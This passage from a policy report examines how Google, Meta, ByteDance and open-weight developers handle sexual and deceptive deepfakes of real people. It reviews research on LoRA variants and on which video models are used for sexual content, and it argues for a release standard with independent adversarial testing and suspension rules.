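| Meta | Image and video tools in its apps | Public figures allowed, but not in sexual or intimate images | A safety framework that doesn't cover this harm | Removed some celebrity chatbots and labelled more AI content |
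| ByteDance | Seedance video models, as online services, and some open-weight models | Loose at first for Seedance 2.0, then stricter | No safety framework | Restricted real people's photographs, then reportedly blocked celebrities |
| Open-weight developers | The models themselves | Whatever the user chooses | Little or nothing on sexual misuse in most cases | Stability AI filtered its training data once, then apparently stopped |

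### Google's model cards

Google released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026 in the Gemini app, YouTube and its film-making tool Flow. The model produces video with sound from text, images, audio and video. In its model card, Google names two safety concerns, deliberate misuse and innocent requests that lead to harmful results. Specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break the rules, automated systems did the same on a larger scale, and Google held an ethics and safety review before release. Google doesn't give the results of the tests or the review, so readers can't tell how often Omni Flash produced a sexual or deceptive video of a real person.

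These are all content-safety tests. Google reports no assessment of Omni Flash under its Frontier Safety Framework. The card only links to the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, in a sentence about Google's similar approach to safety across the Gemini family. Google may have thought that Omni Flash fell outside the framework or that the earlier report was enough, but it doesn't say which.

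Google published more about the catastrophic risks of an older video model. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reports low risks from self-replication, tool use, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but these ratings don't measure the risk of deepfakes. It also reports low rates of forbidden content once filters were on.

According to the same card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviewed the test results to make release decisions. It also reviewed the next model, according to the *Veo 3 Model Card*, which separates the developers' own tests from "assurance" tests that another group ran for independent review. The council could therefore weigh harm to the people depicted when it formally decided whether to release Google's video models, but outsiders don't know how much harm would make it refuse.

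Google often builds its image generators on a general-purpose model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for some details. Testing the underlying model may be a sensible way to check for dangerous knowledge that both models share, but it can't measure the image model's added ability to redraw someone's face. For a later image model, Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind mentions tests for child safety and for how the model represents people, again as part of content safety.

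The models have improved quickly since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists new or updated cards for Omni Flash in August 2026, Nano Banana 2.1 in October and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash in November. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash With Greater Video Creation Controls* (2026) reports that the August version of Omni could extend a video to 40 seconds and use short clips as references for a character's appearance. According to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), the November version keeps faces consistent as the camera moves, matches lips to speech more closely and lets users control each speaker separately. Developers pay $0.07 per second of video, so a 15-second clip costs about $1.05. Google promotes these features for advertisements and product videos, but they would also make a faked confession more convincing.

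### A feature Google held back

Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video. Google restricted this feature at launch "for now" while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. Someone with access to it could have changed the nurse's words in a real recording but kept her face, voice and workplace, which would make the altered video seem genuine.

Google thus held back an ability because of the harm it might do, although no threshold in its safety framework required it to. This suggests that companies will sometimes delay a feature even when a framework doesn't require it. However, Google didn't publish a condition for lifting the restriction, so it could lift it at any time without showing that the danger had fallen.

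In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after users complained about historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. When it began to restore the feature that August, Google said it would not support photorealistic images of identifiable people. The complaints were not about deepfakes, but the episode shows how quickly a company can withdraw a feature when it controls the servers.

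### Meta and photographs from public accounts

Meta allows its tools to depict public figures but prohibits nude, intimate or sexually suggestive images of them. A spokesman explained this rule in August 2025, after Reuters found chatbots on Meta's platforms that posed as celebrities and produced photorealistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath. He blamed poor enforcement. Meta removed about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its findings. According to Reuters, a Meta employee had made at least three of the chatbots.

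The dispute over Meta's 2026 image and video tools has also been about ordinary users. Press reports in July concerned the use of photographs from public accounts. If a company trains a model on such photographs, the model will rarely learn to reproduce a particular private person, because each photograph is one of a vast number. The risk to the person shown is much greater if the company lets a tool use a photograph as the reference for a new image, because the photograph supplies the face directly.

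A public account is not good evidence of consent in either case. People make their accounts public so that strangers can see their pictures, and many did so before image generators existed. A hairdresser who posts her work to attract customers has not agreed to appear in a stranger's video. An opt-out here would have the same weakness as OpenAI's opt-out for public figures.

Unlike Google and OpenAI, Meta has an outside body that publishes criticism of its decisions. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which makes its own rulings, reviews how the company moderates posts on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024, it ruled on two AI-generated nude images of women, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Meta had removed the American image and added it to a bank of known violations so its systems could automatically remove further copies. When a user reported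 the Indian image, Meta closed the report without human review and removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

Meta told the Board that it had relied on press coverage to decide which image to add to the bank. This worried the Board because most victims are not famous and get no press coverage. It asked Meta to base its rule on lack of consent rather than whether an image was "derogatory". Such a rule would also cover the Grok bikini pictures.

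The Board has also criticised Meta over fraud and labelling. In June 2025, it ruled on a fake video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário advertising a game, and concluded that Meta was probably letting through a lot of scam content because its ordinary reviewers lacked the authority to act on it. In March 2026, after reviewing a fake war video, it found that Meta's methods for identifying AI content were not good enough for a fast-moving conflict.

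Meta has followed some of the Oversight Board's advice. In 2024, after an earlier ruling, it began labeling a wider range of AI content instead of removing it. But all of these cases began with a post that people could already see. The Board can tell Meta to take down a fake, but it doesn't decide whether Meta may release the tool that made it.

### ByteDance and Seedance

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and users soon found that it could depict real people with few restrictions. According to press reports, a Chinese technology reviewer uploaded a photograph of his face and got a video that closely imitated his voice, although he had supplied no recording. ByteDance suspended the feature and blocked photographs of real people as references, unless users verified their own identity to make an avatar.

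A second dispute followed within days, over a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of using American films without permission on a massive scale, and Disney sent a legal demand over its characters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. It reportedly blocked celebrity likenesses in the later Seedance 2.5.

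A ban on using strangers' photographs protects a nurse as well as Tom Cruise, because it doesn't depend on who is in the picture. A block on celebrities is useful when the model has learned a famous face from its training data and can reproduce it from a name alone. But it only works for people the company has listed, and no company has a list of every private individual.

Film studios also had stronger legal tools than most people in the videos, because they could claim copyright in characters and footage, while nobody holds copyright in a face. ByteDance restricted ordinary people's photographs before Disney complained, though after a well-known reviewer had embarrassed the company. This order doesn't quite fit the explanation that ByteDance responded mainly to the threat of lawsuits, since it would then probably have protected celebrities and cartoon characters first.

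ByteDance made these changes only after release. But like Google, it could make them for every user at once, which it can't do for its open-weight video models.

### Why filters don't bind someone who downloads a model

People who download an open-weight model can turn off its filter because it is on their own computer, whereas users can't reach the filters when a company runs the generator. The developer doesn't see what they make and has no account to close. A licence may forbid sexual deepfakes, but the developer is unlikely to learn of violations.

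OpenAI kept DALL·E 2, released in 2022, on its own servers, filtered nudity from its training data, and checked prompts and outputs. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web images that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material, and had a filter that users could easily disable. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual deepfakes. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale. This does not rule out such use, especially since researchers did get some sexual content past OpenAI's filters.

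Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, argued that users were responsible for using the model ethically and legally. As Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge, open release also lets independent researchers study how models work and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. But the argument about users' responsibility is weaker for open-weight models than it was for Grok, because xAI could at least identify and ban users who broke its rules.

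### How many versions target real people?

To make a variant that depicts a particular person, users usually train an add-on, called a LoRA, on photographs of that person. The LoRA adjusts the model's behaviour while leaving its original parameters unchanged. Users can share it as a small file, so others don't have to repeat the work. As few as 20 images and a consumer-grade computer may be enough to train one.

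Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted how many such variants people were sharing publicly. The three Oxford researchers began with a model-sharing site popular with hobbyists, where uploaders could tag a model as depicting a celebrity. They collected the records of every model with this tag from November 2022 to December 2024:

- There were 34,439 variants, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times, or about 433 times each on average.
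- About 80% were LoRAs.
- Uploaders had tagged 6,883 as female and 99 as male. Most had neither tag.
- Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups.
- More than 1,000 had tags related to Instagram, and at least one showed a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

A few people uploaded a large share of the variants. One user uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one each. Banning the most active accounts could therefore slow the supply of new variants, but it would not affect files that others had already downloaded.

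The researchers then examined variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on the hobbyist site and on Hugging Face. They excluded little-used variants and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to judge whether each was meant to depict a real person. They found 810 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion, about 7% of that model's total, and 1,271 of Flux, or 29%. About 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women. By December 2024, four months after Flux was released, 44% of that month's Flux LoRAs in the sample depicted real people.

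These numbers measure supply and demand for likenesses, not for sexual images specifically. Someone might download a variant that depicts an actress to make a birthday card. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. But the site banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be vague about their intentions. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images, so they could not test what the variants produced or how realistic the images were.

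The count also leaves out variants that people didn't publish, and a pupil who trains one on a classmate has little reason to share it with strangers. Repeat downloads by the same person and variants that appear on both sites may inflate the count. Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind during the study, and Google competes with the developers of these models, but the researchers published their criteria, which makes it easier for others to check the counts.

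### Which video models do people use for sexual content?

Kamachee and colleagues asked a similar question about video. They identified ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. From more than 50 websites and chat groups, they chose those where they could count results: six Reddit forums, the hobbyist site and an archive of its content. They then divided each family's share of sexual results by its share of other results. A ratio above 1 means the family was more prominent in sexual content than in other content.

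| Model family and developer | Mentions on Reddit | Variants on the hobbyist site and archive | Videos on the hobbyist site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x, Alibaba | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, Stability AI | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo, Tencent | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video, Lightricks | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The other six families scored below 1 on every available measure. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that all four families in the table are disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is good for Wan but mixed for the other three, each of which exceeds 1 on only one measure. Even Wan's dominance partly reflects its general popularity, since it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on the hobbyist site and 91% of the other videos.

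The researchers used sexual content of any kind as a stand-in for non-consensual images because they could not count those directly. A model popular for invented characters could therefore score high without being used much against real people. They also searched only English-language sites and relied on the sites' own search tools.

Usage can also change quickly. When the researchers ran the Reddit comparison for Grok's video tool in November 2025, the ratio was only 0.58. Within two months, Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour on X. A model that looks relatively safe in a survey like this may simply not yet have the feature that makes abuse easy.

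### What can a developer still change?

Users can remove any safeguard added around an open-weight model, so the developer's longest-lasting safeguards are choices about what the model learns. The simplest is to remove sexual images from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Mostaque reportedly said that an open model shouldn't be able to depict both children and nudity, since users could combine the two.

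Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on the hobbyist site:

| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Search results for sexual images | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Included | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL, July 2023 | Not disclosed | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

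Filtering appears to have worked, but less well than the raw counts suggest. The ratios in the table imply that Stable Diffusion 2 had only about 930 non-sexual variants, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first generation. People largely avoided the model whatever their purpose, so sexual variants would have become rare even if the filter had done nothing. The last column adjusts for this and still shows a fall of about 60%, though other changes to the model may explain part of it.

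The filter may have made the model unpopular. Some users wrote that they had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, while others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI went back to training on sexual images for SDXL, although the company didn't disclose this. If they are right, users who wanted fewer restrictions pushed the company to change its policy.

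Filtering can also be ineffective. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the most popular model family for sexual video. Alibaba didn't answer the researchers' request for details, so outsiders can't tell why the filtering failed.

A developer can also train a finished model to lose an ability, which is called unlearning. Users can often restore the ability with a little further training, but newer methods are harder to undo. A model treated with one of them resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. Most of this research has used image models, so it is less certain how well unlearning works for video.

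To find out whether either method has worked, testers need to imitate someone who downloads the model and retrains it. Developers could also offer the model as an online service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the parameters later. Kamachee and colleagues looked for these practices in the technical reports of all ten video families and asked the developers for more information:

| Practice | Families for which the developer reported it |
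|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images from training data | 2 of 10 |
| Unlearning or protection against retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Testing after harmful retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Mentioning non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | 5 of 10 |

Only one developer replied to the researchers, and its brief answer is the source for one of the two entries in the filtering row and one of the two in the testing row. The researchers read only English documents, and some developers may have done more than they reported. But the most common measure, a licence term, is also the least enforceable.

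Two of the ten families, AnimateDiff-Lightning and SeedVR2, came from ByteDance. AnimateDiff-Lightning's licence prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery. ByteDance reported none of the listed practices for SeedVR2, but that model mainly restores and sharpens existing video, so it poses less risk on its own.

These methods would do little to protect the nurse. A model without sexual training data can still show a woman in a hospital corridor, and a developer can't remove ordinary faces and speech from the training data without ruining the product. Her best protection against an open-weight fake is that nobody has made or shared a model variant trained to depict her.

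### Policing the altered versions

Most people who use these variants don't make them, so the sites that host them can affect how easy they are to find. Hawkins and colleagues found that both sites had relevant rules but applied them unevenly. Hugging Face prohibited content that depicted people without their explicit consent, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake variants in the sample. The hobbyist site prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages but allowed models that could make such images, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual example images.

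The hobbyist site was much stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no variants there meant to produce photorealistic images of minors. Hosts can evidently enforce a rule when they prioritize it, although the worst material may have moved to private groups.

In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment companies, the hobbyist site banned models of real people altogether. In response, users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The ban still made a difference, since 5,000 is only about a seventh of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, but others may have survived in places that nobody measured.

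Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles are worthwhile even if determined users get around them, partly because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. As evidence, they cite an online piracy study which concluded that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is only suggestive, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a sexual fake of a classmate has no legal substitute and may keep looking.

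When the researchers searched both sites in May 2026 for words often associated with sexual deepfakes, they found more than 29,000 models. The words don't prove what a model is for, and many of the models may depict invented adults. A host would have to examine them more closely to know, and would need evidence of consent for any that depict a real person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring that evidence before an upload, so the burden would fall on the uploader rather than on the person depicted, who would otherwise have to discover the model.

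## Should frontier safety frameworks cover these harms?

The risk of sexual images of real people is a strong reason to hold back a model's release, while the case is weaker for most other uses of a likeness. But frontier safety frameworks are an awkward place for a rule about withholding release on these grounds. They set thresholds for what a model can do, and almost any good image generator is already capable enough to harm someone. Whether a product is safe depends mostly on its safeguards. A separate release standard that measures safeguards would probably work better, backed by legal requirements for companies that refuse to adopt it.

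### Why the list of risks is short

The fullest defence of limiting frameworks to a short list of risks is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Most deepfakes fail the Forum's test of scale, even if they meet its other three criteria (marginal risk, credibility, and speed or irreversibility). The Forum notes that the nuclear and financial industries also separate manageable risks from exceptional ones. Under Britain's National Risk Register, for example, an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. Sorting risks this way lets a company match its effort to the danger.

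The Frontier Model Forum also considers if-then commitments particularly valuable for dangers that have not yet appeared. Deepfake abuse is already happening, so a developer could argue that ordinary methods, such as counting complaints and improving filters, suit it better.

Another argument for leaving these harms out is that governments generally agree about the dangers the frameworks cover, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. This supports leaving out political satire, which some countries protect and others punish, but not CSAM or NCII, which the US, Britain and the EU have all legislated against.

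### Do small harms add up?

The Forum's criterion gives more weight to single disasters than to many separate harms. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received 4,700 reports involving generative AI and child sexual exploitation in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The reports cover grooming guides as well as images, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Even so, a company that looks only for catastrophes could miss a problem of this size.

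A developer could reply that a running total has no natural limit. Phones and email contribute to a lot of fraud and harassment, but nobody expects the companies that provide them to have a catastrophe plan for it. It is also unclear how many cases of humiliation should count as much as one death.

This reply is a good objection to converting deepfakes into deaths or dollars, but not to counting deepfakes. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks already accounts for a larger volume of ordinary attacks. A company could similarly set a limit on how many people its own product shows in sexual images without their consent.

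A more practical concern is that each new category would take up some of the limited time of the executives who decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But OpenAI already tests its image filters, so the main extra work for executives would be deciding what to do when a product failed. The developers' stronger objection is that covering deepfakes might lead to covering other harms, since chatbots that encourage self-harm have at least as good a case for inclusion.

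### Irreversible for whom?

An intimate fake can do irreversible harm to the person it shows. Ding and colleagues describe psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm, and victims who withdraw from online life because they fear harassment. Deleting the file doesn't restore a lost job, and the victim still may not know who kept a copy.

The Forum focuses instead on disasters that leave developers too little time to respond. A developer could argue that it can fix a weak filter after the first few cases and still protect everyone else, but that it could not do so after helping someone release a pathogen.

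That difference is real, but the argument, like iterative deployment, relies on the first victims to reveal the fault. Irreversibility makes prevention more valuable than a later apology or takedown, even though it doesn't make the harm larger. It therefore supports testing before release, even for harms far short of a catastrophe.

### Are lower cost and greater realism marginal risk?

Kamachee and colleagues write that early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach an image model a particular face from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online became a possible target.

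A tool that lets a pupil without technical skill make a fake nude of a classmate adds marginal risk by the Forum's own definition. The Forum lists "democratizing dangerous capabilities" as one way a model can add risk, and its example is a tool that lets unskilled people build chemical weapons. The same reasoning applies to fake nudes, though the harm is much smaller.

Realism matters less than cost for sexual fakes. Ding and colleagues report that the cruder face-swaps of the 2010s were already extremely harmful to the women in them. Realism matters much more for impersonation fraud, because the victim has to believe the caller.

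Developers can answer that tools for making these images are already widely available. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Graphika that 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, before OpenAI released Sora or xAI released Grok Imagine.

How convincing this is depends on the baseline, and companies use different ones. In mid-2025, according to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Microsoft compared a model with tools available at the time, including open-weight ones, and Meta's comparison included other frontier models. The same generator could look like a large advance under one baseline and a small one under another, as with Google's two comparisons.

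The Grok episode suggests that comparing models alone is too narrow. Nobody knows how many of the people who made sexualised images with Grok would otherwise have used a nudifier app, but Grok's convenience and built-in audience probably accounted for much of the volume.

The Forum suggests that companies could promise safeguards at least as strict as the industry's current level and share information about them. This would discourage a race to the bottom, but it would do little if the current level were already too low.

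### Can a test see context, and can a policy stop a release?

A developer can also object that testing the model can't show how people will use its footage or, as in the nurse's case, whether the person in it consented.

But weapons research has the same problem. The Forum acknowledges that knowledge which speeds up drug discovery could also help someone make a biological weapon, and the companies still test their models for that knowledge. A developer could reply that refusing many honest biologists may be worthwhile if it prevents one pandemic. Safeguards that mistakenly refuse cartoonists prevent much less harm, so developers should tolerate fewer of those mistakes.

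This is a reason to set different rules for different kinds of images. A developer can refuse to make sexual images of real people by default, with exceptions for people who prove they consent to appear in them. That would restrict little legitimate work, since few satirists need a photorealistic nude of a real person, even though many need a politician's face.

The Forum also says that broader policies cover the harms that frameworks leave out, but a usage policy can't hold back a release. Developers do sometimes delay features anyway, as Google did with its tool for changing speech in videos, but outsiders can't hold them to a condition for release that they haven't published.

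Adding a harm to a framework doesn't guarantee that developers will keep their commitments on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. If developers can loosen their rules for biological weapons this way, they could also loosen a rule for deepfakes.

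### What outside graders count

Outside graders mostly do not penalise a framework for omitting synthetic media of real people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed only what the companies had written and did not test whether the measures worked.

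Their checklist for risk coverage has four main items:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- manipulation or persuasion
- loss of control, including automated AI research

Google, the only company to cover all four, scored 75% for coverage. Companies are also scored on whether they explain what they left out, and Google got 10% for this. But that score covers only items left out from the same checklist, so a company loses no points for failing to explain why it left out deepfakes.

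Cohere got the lowest coverage score, 10%, even though its framework lists child sexual exploitation. The checklist has no item for that risk, and Cohere left out several risks that are on it. Adding deepfakes to the checklist would have only a small effect, because coverage makes up just 5% of the total score.

Stelling and colleagues identify a related weakness. They gave every company 10% or less for finding new types of risk before release. For finding them after release, xAI scored 10%, while Meta and Cohere scored highest at 50%. A company with a good process for finding new risks might have noticed the abuse of Grok's "spicy" setting and treated it as a warning.

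The Future of Life Institute's index counts deepfake abuse with other incidents under "Current Harms", and grades frameworks separately using SaferAI's indicators. Its reviewers mentioned Grok's sexualised images, including those of minors, when they gave xAI an F for current harms. They gave xAI's framework a D, mainly because it lacks clear decision-making authority and oversight. The two grades count equally towards xAI's overall result, so the images affected the company's reputation for safety but not its framework's grade.

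It is hard to tell how much the episode hurt xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already given the company an F for current harms in December, before the worst of the abuse.

One reviewer in 2026 criticised companies for using an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not explaining how they choose risks. This comes close to criticising the omission of fabricated images, although the reviewer's example was death. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the more general criticism that new safety practices for frontier AI often don't match established risk management.

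Neither group of graders assessed ByteDance or the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux, so a better checklist would still miss some of the companies whose generators matter most.

### Three remedies

Developers could add a likeness category to their frameworks or agree on a separate release standard for generative media. Governments could instead deal with the problem through product law.

| Remedy | Whom it would bind | Main advantage | Main weakness |
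|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness category in the frameworks | Companies that have a framework | It would put the release decision before senior staff | It would leave out ByteDance and many open-weight developers, and companies could rewrite it |
| Separate release standard | Any developer that adopts it | It could test the finished product and its safeguards | It would be voluntary unless a law or a major customer required it |
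| Product law | Every company that sells in the country | It can impose penalties and reach companies that would never sign a pledge | It is slow, often covers only sexual content, and may leave key terms to the courts |

The likeness category has a design problem because nearly every modern image generator would cross a capability threshold as soon as it was trained. Only the later decision about safeguards would be informative, and companies usually define adequate safeguards loosely. Even if Google used its lower tier for "significant" harm, it would still have to specify how well the safeguards must work.

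A separate standard could start with the safeguards. It could also cover a company that makes only video models and has no reason to write a plan for biological weapons risks. But developers might write an easy test for themselves.

Product law avoids that conflict of interest, but legislators have trouble saying who is responsible. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several criminalise creating such images without clearly defining the "creator". The term could mean the user, the company that runs the app or the developer of the model.

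The EU's ban on tools for making NCII and CSAM is clearer on this point, and a release standard could help regulators decide which safeguards count as "reasonable" under the ban. The ban would then give companies a reason to meet the standard. Using both seems better than using either alone, provided that regulators can demand more when a product meets the standard but still causes serious harm.

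### An example of a release standard

Frontier safety frameworks have used numerical limits before. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's August 2025 framework set a maximum answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But xAI didn't connect the limit to any particular safeguards. A useful standard has to state what the company must do when it exceeds the limit.

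Suppose a company wants to release a tool that turns an uploaded photograph into a five-second video. All the limits in this standard are invented:

1. **Adversarial test.** Testers make 10,000 attempts to produce a sexual video from photographs of adult volunteers. Undressing someone to underwear or swimwear counts. The testers must be 95% confident that the tool fails on fewer than 0.1% of such attempts.
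2. **Harmless requests.** Testers make 500 legitimate requests in each of four groups: satire, journalism, film and family use. The tool may refuse no more than 5% in any group.
3. **Independent checking.** An outside laboratory runs both tests and keeps the prompts secret, so that the company can't tune its filters to them. Money for the work comes from a shared industry fund.
4. **Suspension.** The company switches the feature off within 24 hours if the laboratory confirms sexual videos of 20 different people in one week without their consent, or if a published method of attack works in at least 5 of 50 tries. The feature stays off until it passes a new version of the test.

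The Future of Life Institute found that some existing outside tests depend on payment from the developer. The shared fund addresses this problem.

A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about ten failures in 10,000 attempts, but the test allows only four, to make it less likely that a tool passes by luck. With four failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.092%. With five, that upper limit rises to about 0.105%, so the tool doesn't pass.

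The limit is strict. A tool with the 0.52% failure rate from OpenAI's September 2026 test for sexual content would fail about 52 times in 10,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used different prompts and did not limit the test to real people.

A large company could run the test without spending much money or attention. Google charges $0.07 per second of video for its latest Omni model, so 10,000 five-second videos would cost $3,500. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours.

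| Case | Would the standard catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's editing button, if the same test covered images | Yes, before release | At the failure rates Reuters found, Grok would have exceeded four failures within about ten attempts |
| A new way around the filters | Yes, after someone publishes it | The laboratory could repeat the attack and trigger a suspension |
| Sexual images of children | Partly | Most testers can't lawfully try to make them, so they would have to rely on results for adults and on age checks |
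| A sexual fake that its maker keeps private | Only if the filters stop it | The victim can't report a video she doesn't know about |
| The nurse's false confession | No | The video isn't sexual |
| A fake executive on a live call | No | The standard doesn't test for fraud |
| An altered copy of an open-weight model | No | The developer can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded |

The standard could protect the nurse if it allowed realistic speech only from people who had registered their likeness. But a politician would be unlikely to register to help a satirist, and a journalist could no longer reconstruct an unfilmed speech. Film-makers could register their actors but might not get permission from the living subject of a critical biography. Exempting politicians would help the satirist, but it would also allow a forged clip just before an election. For non-sexual footage, visible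 labels and a fast complaints process seem a better compromise than a ban, although they would protect the nurse less well.

Even the narrower standard would have drawbacks. Suppose the tool refused 5 of the family requests, 10 of the film requests, 20 of the journalism requests and 55 of the satire requests. It would fail the standard because it refused 11% of the satire requests, even though it refused only 4.5% of requests overall. The company would have to make its filter more accurate, since loosening it might let more sexual videos through. A film-maker who wanted a nude scene would need a way to prove the actor's consent. A reporter who wanted to recreate a sexual deepfake for a story about abuse would probably have to do without the recreation.

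Safeguards are also weak against persistent users. If a tool fails to block 0.1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company would still need to quickly close the accounts of people who keep trying.

The suspension rule would still leave some victims. A company could pass the test and produce sexual videos of 19 people every week, or up to 988 different people a year, without ever triggering a suspension. A lower limit would protect more people but cause more interruptions for everyone else. Companies may be reluctant to publish a limit because they would be admitting that some harm will continue. The Forum says decisions about acceptable risk need public discussion, and that discussion would be easier if people could see how much harm a company was prepared to accept.
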